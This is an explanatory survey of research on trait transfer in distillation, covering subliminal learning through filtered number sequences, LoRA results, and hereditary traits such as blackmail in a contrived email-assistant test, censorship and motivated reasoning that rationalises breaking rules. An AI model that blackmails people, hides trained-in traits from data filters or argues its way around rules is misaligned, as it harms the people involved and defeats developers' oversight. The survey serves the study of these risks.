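Suppose a model has two parameters and one output, with J = (1, 2) and D = (0.3, −0.1). Then JD = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the student's step is proportional to (0.1, 0.2). The student's second parameter goes up, although the teacher's went down. The inner product of (0.1, 0.2) and D is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which equals 0.1², as the formula requires. Because this is positive, the student still moves towards the teacher overall.

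Language models are trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. That puts a weighting matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the inner product still can't be negative. The result holds on average when hard labels are sampled from the teacher.

Even for two copies of one model, the argument covers only a single small step, and it gives the direction of the student's movement but not its size. If JD is zero for some input, the student learns nothing from that input.

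The argument doesn't apply to a small teacher and a larger student. If the teacher has 160 million parameters and the student 410 million, D is a list of 160 million numbers and Δ a list of 410 million, so they have no inner product. The models also don't share a starting point θ₀. If two models are the same size but start from different parameters, D and Δ do have an inner product, but it can have any sign, because the student's Jacobian differs from the teacher's and the gap between their outputs includes every difference between the two base models as well as the trait.

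This removes the reason to expect a hidden trait to pass between such models, but it doesn't prove that one can't. Experiments are needed to settle the question.

### What in the numbers carries the trait

The calculation also doesn't show which of the teacher's numbers carry the preference. In 2025, Zur and colleagues suggested that entangled tokens carry it. A language model computes the probabilities of all its tokens from a much shorter list of internal values, so it can't set each probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise the probability of an unrelated token such as "087". A teacher that favours owls would then write "087" more often, and training a copy of it to write "087" would make "owl" more likely.

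Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect survived even when they trained students only on tokens without such links. They traced it instead to divergent tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they left those positions out of the training loss, the effect disappeared.

Evidence is mixed on whether individual numbers matter or only their order. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which sharply reduced the transfer, so the sequence seemed to matter. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher's answers began with each number, then made new lists by drawing every number independently from those frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with 1 billion. The signal seems to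 depend more on number frequencies in some models than in others.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) computed a steering vector, a single direction in the teacher's internal activations. They averaged the activations under the instruction to love an animal and subtracted the average under a neutral instruction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students learned almost nothing of the preference. When they left it in, training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behaviour.

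This suggests why the effect stays within one model. A steering vector for owls makes a model talk about owls, which a filter catches. It also slightly changes which random numbers the model chooses, in a way that depends on the model's parameters and that a filter would probably miss. Learning the owl vector is an easy way for a copy of the teacher to predict those numbers better, but it may not help another model. Blank and colleagues tested ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model's steering vectors made its own numbers easier to predict, while OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

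Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed which animal a model named without using a teacher. They calculated which numbers pushed the model towards or away from an animal, then trained it on uniformly random numbers with selected ones left out of the loss. The links between numbers and animals must therefore already exist in the student. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. A small teacher's numbers would match the larger student's links only by luck or because both models had learned similar ones.

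### The dispute over LoRA

Most of the experiments on open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small added set. For each large table of parameters, LoRA learns a correction that is the product of two thin tables. Their shared width, the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have.

Nief and colleagues varied the rank and concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA. Each student was a copy of its teacher, either Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma 3 4B, and was trained on 10,000 number sequences. In Qwen, the effect was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for a preference for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, and faded at high ranks. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the original parameters, did not transfer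 any of the preferences.

Nief and colleagues trained every rank at the same learning rate, although the lowest ranks need much larger ones. Feng and colleagues reproduced the hump with that setting, but it disappeared when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The preference was then passed on most strongly at rank 1, and the effect fell steadily up to rank 256. The same pattern held for dolphins. The hump is therefore not good evidence that a developer could avoid the problem by fine-tuning every parameter.

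Full fine-tuning needed more data than rank-1 training to pass on the preference. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 sequences, students trained at every rank and with full fine-tuning acquired the preference strongly. Making more passes over a small set of sequences had much less effect than adding new ones.

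Feng and colleagues explain this by regularisation, which in the previous section helped students ignore a teacher's random errors. A student with many free parameters and few examples can memorise each example separately. A low rank, a penalty on large changes or a lot of data makes memorising harder, so the student instead learns a simpler change that accounts for all the examples, such as adopting the teacher's preference. One student trained at rank 128 on 10,000 sequences never named cats, but with a tuned penalty it did so 78% of the time. Regularising a student to protect it from noisy labels may therefore make it more likely to pick up hidden traits, at least when the teacher is a copy of it.

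Other results count against the LoRA explanation. Tang and colleagues found the effect in a fully fine-tuned Pythia model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students based on Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text, kept most of the effect at LoRA ranks up to 256. The fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that favored cats still generated cats more often than the original model did.

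But Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates at which the trait was strongest, so their figures are better evidence that a trait can pass to the student than that it usually will. A developer would more likely choose the rate by how well the student predicts new data. When Feng and colleagues chose that way, the cat and dolphin traits still passed at low ranks, but the owl and dog traits barely passed at any rank.

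Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt, a standing instruction that chat models usually receive before the conversation. Qwen's default prompt gives its name and maker. A student trained at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with that prompt in place, named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt. With an empty prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Training at rank 8 with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT gave 97.9% under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the prompt used in training, so they don't show whether more data would make the trait less dependent on it. A developer who tests under one prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

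### A smaller teacher in the same family

Tang and colleagues directly tested whether a hidden preference can pass between models of different sizes, using two of EleutherAI's Pythia base models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with "dog", had them write number sequences, and trained students on 10,000 of those sequences after filtering. They then compared the probability these students gave to "dog" with the probability given by control students, which were trained on numbers from the teacher's base model before it was fine-tuned to prefer "dog".

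The effect between different models was small and depended on the training settings, so the researchers ran thousands of combinations. The table shows how many students gave "dog" a higher probability than the best control for that pair of models did. The gains cover only those students and are in percentage points over the matching control.

| Teacher → student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
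|---|---|---|---|
| 160M → same model | 96.0% | 49.0 | 98.9 |
| 160M → 160M, same starting parameters, different data order | 53.9% | 10.4 | 85.7 |
| 160M → 160M, different starting parameters and data order | 14.4% | 5.6 | 61.1 |
| 410M → 160M, different data order | 10.9% | 4.0 | 37.1 |
| 160M → 410M, different data order | 20.2% | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Something passes from the smaller model to the larger one. By chance, at most about 5% of the students in the last row would have beaten every control, but 20.2% did. A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, though early experiments suggested it was. It still makes a very large difference, because most of the effect disappears when two models start from different parameters, even if they are the same size.

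The larger student's gains were small. Half of the successful runs gained less than 1.4 points, and the best of 3,600 runs gained 10. Even these figures may overstate the effect, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. Averaged over all runs, transfer from smaller to larger models was about equal to transfer from larger to smaller, so the low figures don't show that larger students are less susceptible to hidden traits.

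More data might make the effect stronger, as it does when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. In the closest test, Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million sequences from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that favored cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student trained on the same sequences did so in 57% to 80%.

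The result was very different when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied a soft label for each next token. The teachers had learned from made-up documents that bears are the best-loved animal. The 160-million-parameter teacher passed this preference to every larger Pythia student tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, about as well as it did to a copy of itself. When the 160-million-parameter model was the student, it picked up little of the preference from larger teachers.

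The researchers had screened mentions of bears out of the student's text. But the teacher's probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including the word "bear", so anyone who looked at them could see the preference. To test how much this mattered, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position and removed 43 tokens for animal names from the loss. Almost none of the preference then passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one, though some still passed between copies of the 160-million-parameter model. They didn't repeat this test with the larger students.

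On present evidence, a larger student can pick up at most a faint version of a hidden preference from a small teacher's numbers. It can pick up a strong preference from the teacher's soft labels, but mainly because the preference is openly visible in them. If a larger student trained on a small model's written answers strongly shows one of that model's habits, subliminal learning is an unlikely cause. The cause is more likely something in the answers that a reader could find, even if the filters missed it. Subliminal learning is a more serious possibility when a model trains on labels from an earlier copy of itself, as some of the speech recognisers described earlier do.

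## Do everyday traits pass to a student from a different model family?

A hidden preference hardly passes between unrelated models, but most of a model's habits are visible in its answers, such as their length, its reaction to criticism and the subjects it avoids. A student trained on those answers may pick up any of these habits. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied what it calls hereditary traits, which are behaviours of a teacher that reappear in a student trained on the teacher's rollouts.

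In several experiments, deleting the answers that showed such a trait did almost nothing to stop the trait from passing to the student, even when teacher and student came from different companies. Replacing those answers with another model's worked much better.

### Changes that aren't inheritance

An earlier study shows why inheritance is hard to recognise. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) trained three students on two teachers' answers to 52,000 general-purpose prompts and measured how the students' toxicity, social bias, style and other properties changed. They call such changes passive inheritance because nobody had selected the answers for any particular property. One teacher, LLaMa2-7B, was smaller than two of its students, LLaMa2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B (a mixture of experts with about 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active).

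The table shows all three students of the 7-billion-parameter teacher, before and after training. For toxicity, the researchers scored 25 continuations of each of 300 provocative texts from 0 to 100, then averaged the score of the most toxic continuation of each text. Length is the average number of tokens in an answer, and the last column is the average score on seven tests of reasoning and common sense.

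| Student of LLaMa2-7B | Toxicity | Length | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B itself | 71.7 → 64.4 | 197 → 191 | 60.0 → 61.1 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 64.2 → 79.7 | 199 → 257 | 62.9 → 62.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 65.2 → 86.5 | 148 → 346 | 70.2 → 65.6 |

The teacher became less toxic when it trained on its own answers, but both larger students became more toxic. They ended up well above the teacher's original toxicity score of 71.7, so they can't simply have copied its level. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier research in which fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers seemed to undo some of models' safety training.

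Answer length is an equally misleading sign of inheritance. Mixtral's answers more than doubled in length after it trained on LLaMa2-7B's, far exceeding the teacher's own average. But LLaMa2-7B's answers also grew, from 197 tokens to 330, when it trained on those of Mixtral, the terser model. A side effect of training on another model's text explains these increases better than inheritance does.

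LLaMa2-13B's social bias moved toward its teacher's on age but away from it on disability. On a test where zero means no bias, its age score fell from 29.1 to 22.0, close to the teacher's 20.3. Its disability score rose from 7.7 to 13.9, although the teacher scored only 5.7. The age scores alone would suggest that the student had inherited its teacher's bias.

The students' preferences look more like an inherited trait. The researchers had models judge pairs of answers, some written by LLaMa2 models and some by Mixtral models. After training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, Mixtral chose answers from the LLaMa2 family 43.8% of the time, 4.4 percentage points more often than before. Its agreement with human raters fell by 9.9 points. The student's base model still affected its preferences more than the training data did. But a developer who uses a large model as a judge may want to know which model's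 answers it was trained on, even if those answers contained no judgements.

Shimabucoro and colleagues also used the effect on purpose, which they call active inheritance. For each prompt x they collected several candidate answers and trained the student only on the one that scored highest on some measure f:

$$y^{*}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_k\}} f(x, y)$$

To reduce toxicity, they chose the candidate answer with the lowest score instead of the highest. With ten candidates per prompt, all from LLaMa2-7B, Mixtral's toxicity fell from 65.2 to 43.2. When they chose among the candidates at random, it rose to 70.3 instead. Training on selected answers from the smaller model therefore made the larger one less toxic than either had been at the start. Many of the prompts were provocative, so the student trained on plenty of calm answers to nasty text.

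### Exchanging the teacher's answers

To separate inheritance from such side effects, Google DeepMind used the same student and prompts and varied only the teacher. The student was Gemini 3 Flash, which has three traits that some other models lack.

One trait is date confusion. When Gemini summarises a document from 2026, it sometimes expresses doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year is 2026. The researchers measured how often this happened across 800 such prompts. Another trait is blackmail in a highly contrived test. This was a modified version of a test in which a model works as an email assistant and finds compromising information about an employee. The last trait is negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another model rated the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

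For comparison they needed a second training recipe that produces a model without these traits, and they chose that of Olmo 3, an open model. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from its fine-tuning data and kept them fixed. Then they made four training sets that differed only in the answers:

- the original Olmo answers, which came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1
- answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro
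- answers from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model
- answers from GLM 5.1, another Chinese model.

A fresh copy of Gemini 3 Flash's base model was trained on each set. Google hasn't published the size of either Gemini model, but Pro is presumably larger than Flash, so the teacher in the main comparison is probably larger than the student.

Date confusion and blackmail in the student depended on the teacher. Both persisted when the student trained on Gemini's answers but not when it trained on the Olmo answers. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's. Students matched their teachers only loosely, showing less date confusion but more blackmail.

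Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and after that it made little difference which teacher wrote the answers. The student's base model also seems to matter, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data.

Lower ability doesn't account for the whole difference in blackmail between the students. A model can't blackmail anyone if it doesn't notice the opportunity, and the finished Olmo model almost never noticed it, so training on Olmo answers might have made Gemini less capable too. The researchers checked how often each student recognised the opportunity in its reasoning. The student trained on Olmo answers did so slightly less often than the others, but when it did, it was still the least likely to go through with the blackmail.

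### Deleting prompts and swapping answers

The researchers then mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers in a single training set. When they chose at random whose answer to use for each prompt, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail appeared with fewer of Gemini's answers, although the measurements were noisier.

They also chose prompts by subject. Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date in 734 of the 10,000 cases and involved role-play in 540. The researchers expected the date prompts to matter for date confusion and the role-play prompts to matter for blackmail. The table shows the same result for both traits.

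| Relevant prompts (5–7% of the data) | All other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |

Deleting the relevant prompts from Gemini's data barely affected the trait. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed it, even though Gemini still supplied more than 90% of the training set.

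This makes sense because after a deletion, the student has no examples of how to handle a date in 2026, so it extends what it has learned from Gemini's other answers. After a swap, it has several hundred examples of an assistant handling dates normally. Since removing the teacher's examples achieved almost nothing alone, most of the swap's effect must come from the better examples that replace them.

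A successful swap therefore doesn't prove that the trait came from the swapped answers. If it had come only from those answers, deleting them would have worked too. Gemini's answers to the relevant prompts are enough to cause the trait (fourth row of the table), and so are its other answers (third row).

Google DeepMind explains the blackmail by Gemini's readiness to play roles, which would lead a student that picks it up to play the blackmailer too. Some other results make role-play look less special. The researchers tried three more groups of prompts, such as those that one of the models refused to answer, and almost all of them affected blackmail. One group was only 89 refused prompts from a single safety dataset, less than 1% of the training set, yet putting Gemini's answers to them into Olmo's data increased blackmail. For date confusion, by contrast, only the date prompts had more effect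 than their share of the data would predict.

### A teacher from another company

Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash come from the same developer and may share much of their pretraining data, so a stronger test needs a teacher and student with less in common. Conmy ran such tests with open models in 2026. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda credit that work with showing that blackmail, negative emotion and political censorship can pass between models, even after filtering.

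The blackmail experiment comes closest to pairing a small teacher with a larger student. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, and the student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters in total and 12 billion active. The student therefore has almost four times as many total parameters as the teacher, but fewer than half as many active ones.

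Gemma blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. Nemotron, which had already been trained as an assistant, did so in 7 of 150 runs when its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans, and never did without that conflict. Conmy then had Gemma answer 20,000 prompts of the kind used to train Olmo 3 and used LoRA to fine-tune Nemotron on the answers. Of the prompts, 844 (4.2%) seemed to involve role-play, and Conmy tried the same treatments as Google DeepMind.

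| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (Nemotron as released) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The 25.8% comes from 450 runs with three separately trained students, whose individual rates ranged from 21% to 31%. A rise this large is very unlikely to be chance. Deleting the role-play prompts had no effect, but replacing their answers with ones written by Qwen3.5-9B undid about four-fifths of the increase. The same replacement had eliminated the trait with Gemini, but here the rate remained at 8.7%, about four times Qwen3.5-9B's own rate.

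At 9 billion parameters, that model is smaller than Nemotron by either count. The swap is therefore also encouraging evidence that a smaller model can improve a larger one, because training on its answers to 844 prompts corrected most of a bad habit in a model with 120 billion parameters.

In the same test, students smaller than Nemotron rarely blackmailed. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on Gemma's answers, did so in at most 1% of runs, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters did so in 1 of 30. The Llama result is weak evidence that only large students inherit blackmail, because nearly half of that model's attempts broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. Conmy attributes Llama's low rate to these failures.

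The Qwen student's behavior is harder to explain. It followed the scenario reasonably well, came across the emails about an affair, and in one case dismissed them as personal. Unlike Nemotron, it was a base model with no training as an assistant, and the two also differed in design and pretraining data. Nemotron also committed some blackmail before it was trained on Gemma's answers, so the training may have strengthened an existing tendency. With so many differences between the two students, we can't learn much about the effect of size from their results.

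### Negative emotion and censorship

In Conmy's other experiments, the teacher was larger than the student. The teacher for negative emotion was Gemma 3 27B, which is known for despairing replies when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The student was again Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Conmy used a grading model to check all 20,000 of Gemma's answers and deleted the roughly 1,000 that showed any trace of negative emotion.

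The student still showed more distress than a control student trained on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The distress was mild, averaging 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the distressed replies scored 1 or 2, and even the worst were less intense than the teacher's, although one of them included a complaint of "experiencing a mass delusion".

A stricter filter barely helped. Conmy ran the grading model several times and deleted every answer flagged in any run, nearly 2,000 in total. The student's average fell only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Almost all of the newly deleted answers had scored 2 or less, so there was little obvious emotion left to remove.

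In the censorship experiment, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B and the student was a base version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, the teacher actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in the test. The 20,000 training prompts had almost nothing to do with China. Another model searched the data for sensitive content and found four answers, which Conmy deleted. Even so, the student denied about 35% of the facts after training, up from about 1% before. Part of that increase may come from learning to answer questions at all, since a base model often just continues the text.

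Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the training set. When the Qwen teacher answered them, the student denied 48% of the facts. When Gemma 3 answered them, the student denied about 5%, because Gemma is more honest on these subjects and the student again had a better example to learn from. Gemma's answers made up only about 3% of the data. The student had nearly a third as many parameters as its teacher and less than an eighth as many as Gemma, so we can't tell from this result how easily a larger student would pick up censorship or lose it.

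### Why does deletion fail?

Google DeepMind considered seven explanations, and the experiments rule out some of them. One is that pretraining fixes the trait, so any fine-tuning data would bring it out. This is wrong for date confusion and blackmail, because the same Gemini base model lost both traits when other models wrote the fine-tuning answers.

Two more explanations involve the prompts. The prompts might not cover the situation in question, so the student relies on what it learned in pretraining. Or the choice of prompts might itself skew the student's behavior. A student trained only on trick questions would probably behave oddly, however good the answers. But the Gemini students all trained on the same 10,000 prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain why only some of them had the traits. The prompts remain a plausible cause of negative emotion in Gemini, which changed with the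 prompts and hardly at all with the teacher.

Subliminal learning is unlikely as well, because it works strongly only when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Gemini Pro and Flash don't, and Conmy's pairs have even less in common. The Gemini students also had higher blackmail rates than their teacher, whereas a student that simply absorbed the teacher's traits would probably score no higher than the teacher.

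Other explanations involve the persona a model adopts. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers. Fine-tuning may then lead it to infer what kind of assistant would have written all the training answers. If that kind of assistant would also blackmail, deleting a few role-play answers does little to change the inference.

In one version of this idea, the student infers from the data that it is supposed to be Gemini, then behaves the way pretraining text describes Gemini. Conmy tested the equivalent for Gemma by deleting every answer that contained a word such as "Google" or "Gemma" and training again. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma but showed as much negative emotion as before, so at least that trait can pass to a student without the name.

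In the other version, the student infers the persona from the style and content of the answers, without needing a name. A simple form of this also looks wrong, because the three traits did not rise and fall together, as they should have if students inherited a single quality of being like Gemini. A more complicated persona, some parts of which depend on particular kinds of prompts, would fit the results, but it would also fit many other results.

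The remaining explanation is that some answers may contain a trait in such a mild form that no filter catches it, and the student extends it to situations where it becomes obvious. An answer that is slightly too apologetic about a coding mistake doesn't count as distress, but thousands of such answers could teach a student to despair when a user keeps complaining. If the remaining signs had been faint but detectable, Conmy's stricter filter would have weakened the trait in the student. It made little difference, which leaves signs below the grader's lowest threshold or something other than emotion that tends to occur with it. Google DeepMind doesn't claim to know whether mild examples or an inferred persona is responsible. The two may be hard to tell apart even in principle, because a student would infer a persona from the same small signs.

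### When censorship did not pass on

A test by the company CTGT seems to contradict the censorship result. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to train OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 117 billion parameters, on financial reasoning. They expected the student to inherit some censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The student got better at finance but did not become more censored.

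The test paired each politically sensitive question about China with one about a similar event elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with the Gwangju uprising in South Korea. A model that avoids all grim subjects would do badly on both, while a censored one would do worse on the question about China. Asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek blamed bad weather and poor management and wouldn't give a death toll. Asked about the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million.

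Four models from four American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The censorship gap is the average difference between the score on the sensitive question, s, and the score on its twin, c, over n pairs:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c_i)$$

On 76 pairs about politics, the teacher's gap was 45.45 points, while the student's was 0.43 before training and −1.39 after. Another 76 pairs covered economic events with political weight, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.02 points, while the untrained model and the two models trained from it had gaps between 2.58 and 3.94.

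CTGT sells AI to financial firms and promotes its own finance models on the same page as these results, so it profits if customers believe that a Chinese teacher model is harmless. It has released the questions, the scoring method and the models, so others can check the work. Yu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek on their own machines, so that a hosting company's content filter couldn't be mistaken for the model's own censorship.

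This result and Conmy's can both be right, because the training data differed. CTGT's data covered one narrow subject, and a worked calculation of a bond's yield contains little information about how the teacher talks about history or what kind of assistant it is. Conmy's 20,000 prompts covered a wide range of subjects and gave the student far more to generalise from.

The students also differed in their earlier training. GPT-OSS-120B had learned to answer questions, including political ones, before it saw any of DeepSeek's answers, while Conmy's Llama student was a base model that learned to be an assistant from the censored teacher alone. Earlier training as an assistant doesn't fully protect a student, because Nemotron had it and still picked up blackmail, but Nemotron's new data was also broad. Training GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to general prompts would show whether the narrow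 subject or the earlier training protected it.

The CTGT result suggests that a developer can use a teacher's answers to improve a finished model on a technical subject without changing the model's politics. It is much weaker evidence about building an assistant from a base model with a single teacher's answers to everything.

### Learning to make excuses

A teacher can also pass on a way of reasoning, such as motivated reasoning, which means starting from the conclusion one wants and finding arguments for it. A language model that reasons this way may make plausible excuses for breaking a rule it was told to follow. It can develop the habit when reinforcement learning rewards it for something that a later rule forbids.

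In November 2026, koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, tested whether students pick this up from a teacher's written answers. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that earlier training had taught to prefer gambles to guaranteed outcomes, and that sometimes rationalised its choices. An ordinary Qwen3.5-9B served as the control teacher. Each of them wrote its reasoning and final answers for three datasets:

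- dilemmas in which the model could choose either the gamble or the guaranteed option
- dilemmas with a rule that required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with the same rule.

Students of the gambling teacher also became motivated reasoners. This could happen even when both options were allowed throughout the training data, so that no answer could break a rule. A filter for rule violations would remove nothing from such data. The student presumably learns to favour the gamble and argue for it, then continues to do so when a rule forbids it. Unlike a preference hidden in random numbers, the trait is still visible in the data to anyone who looks for one-sided arguments about risk.

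The effect appeared in students from three model families: Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, Gemma 4 with 12 billion, and a Llama model with 8 billion that had previously trained on answers from DeepSeek R1. The Gemma student shows that the effect can pass from a smaller model to a larger one in a different family, although this student has only a third more parameters than its teacher. As koghuashvili points out, the result also means that a developer can't avoid motivated reasoning just by skipping reinforcement learning if the model that writes the training answers was trained with it.

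## Does a larger student inherit less?

When developers fine-tune on a limited number of labels from a small teacher, larger students tend to repeat fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students do. This advantage can disappear as the number of labels grows, and a student trained only on the teacher's labels can end up no better than the teacher, however large the student is.

There are good reasons to expect either outcome. A larger student knows more from pretraining, so it is better placed to overrule a wrong label. It also has more capacity to learn exactly how its teacher errs. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a formula that contains both effects. It extends the linear case described earlier to students that can't express the whole truth:

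$$\text{student's squared error} = \lVert F_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{in}} \rVert^2$$

Here F_out is the part of the truth that the student can't express, and e_in is the part of the teacher's error that it can express. Giving the student more features can only shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The table uses made-up numbers and a teacher with a squared error of 8.

| Student | Truth it can't express | Teacher's error it can express | Student's error |
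|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Large | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The large student can express everything, so it copies the teacher completely. An intermediate size is best, and that size depends on the teacher's errors. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The groups differ only in whether their largest errors lie outside what the student can express.

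This account doesn't fully apply to pretrained language models. Even if a large one can express its teacher's errors, they may be much harder for it to learn than the truth.

### Larger students repeat fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured how often students of different sizes gave the same answer as their teacher. Larger students agreed with the teacher less often, especially on items the teacher had got wrong. The trend also held when the researchers compared losses instead of answers. The result surprised them because the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels and training had not been stopped early. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with the limited data of fine-tuning. Earlier distillation research had similarly found that networks can fail to match another network's predictions even when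 they have the capacity to do so.

This is the best evidence that larger students inherit less, but a student can share a teacher's error without having inherited it. Suppose a teacher makes 100 mistakes on a test. A small student trained on the teacher's labels makes 60 of the same mistakes, but it would have made 40 of them if trained on true labels. A large student makes 45 of them, but would have made only 10 with true labels. The large student shares fewer of the teacher's mistakes, yet the teacher's labels caused 35 of them, compared with 20 for the small student.

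To rule this out, researchers would have to compare each student with a copy trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues made this comparison and found that students copied about 28% of the errors they could have avoided. But all their students had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show a trend with size.

The trend in accuracy also depends on the task. In chess, as described earlier, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap.

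### Overfitting to the teacher

The same experiments also provide evidence that a large student is more vulnerable to its teacher's errors. As described above, accuracy peaked early and then declined when the student was much larger than its teacher. When the two were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. The larger students can't have been memorising repeated examples, since they hadn't yet seen any example twice. They were apparently learning patterns in the teacher's labels that recurred across examples.

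Stopping at the peak gained an estimated 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling. These estimates may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. On language tasks with large gaps, the confidence loss reduced the gain from using true labels instead of the teacher's to decide when to stop, from about 15 points after plain training to about 5.

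Both findings can be true. A large student might repeat 10% of the teacher's errors at its best point and 30% by the end of training, while a small student repeats 40% throughout. The large student gets worse after its best point but still repeats fewer of the errors than the small one.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that larger models memorise wrong labels faster when trained on arithmetic problems with some random wrong answers. But memorising random errors needn't make a model worse at other problems. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on similar problems at first gave the right answers even to problems with wrong labels, and were almost perfect at this by step 4,000. They later memorised the wrong labels, but still solved new problems almost perfectly at the end of training. A large student's extra capacity is therefore harmful mainly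 when the errors are systematic.

### What unlimited labels would do

A larger student can usually reproduce its teacher's function, so unlimited labels would lead it to copy the teacher completely, as described earlier. With few labels, many functions fit about equally well, and pretraining can lead the student to one that is closer to the truth. Each further label rules out some of these functions, until only the teacher's own is left. For this reason, Burns and colleagues expect plain training on infinite data to give a PGR of zero.

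Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) saw this happen in pretraining. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, they trained language models only on a teacher's soft labels, using 8 to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teacher beat it for a while, but with enough tokens, their loss on real text rose again and eventually matched the teacher's.

This is a much harder test than fine-tuning a pretrained model on 50,000 labels, because these students learned everything from the teacher and had no earlier knowledge or real text to correct its errors. But the experiment shows that making the student larger gives no lasting protection against those errors when it learns only from the teacher's labels.

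Mathematical models help to explain what holds a student back from full imitation. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study an infinitely wide student with unlimited data, so that only training time limits it. The student learns each component of the teacher's function at its own speed ψ. After time t it has learned this share of it:

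$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

Suppose the student learns the useful part of the teacher's function at a speed of 1 and the teacher's errors at a speed of 0.01. At t = 5, it has learned 99.3% of the useful part and only 4.9% of the errors. By t = 500, it has also learned 99.3% of the errors, and if training never stops, it reproduces the teacher.

Even with early stopping, the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. For example, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can't produce a student with an error below 0.01. For simple targets, stopping at the right time brings the student's error down to the same order as this limit. The result relies on an approximation that closely matches the researchers' simulations.

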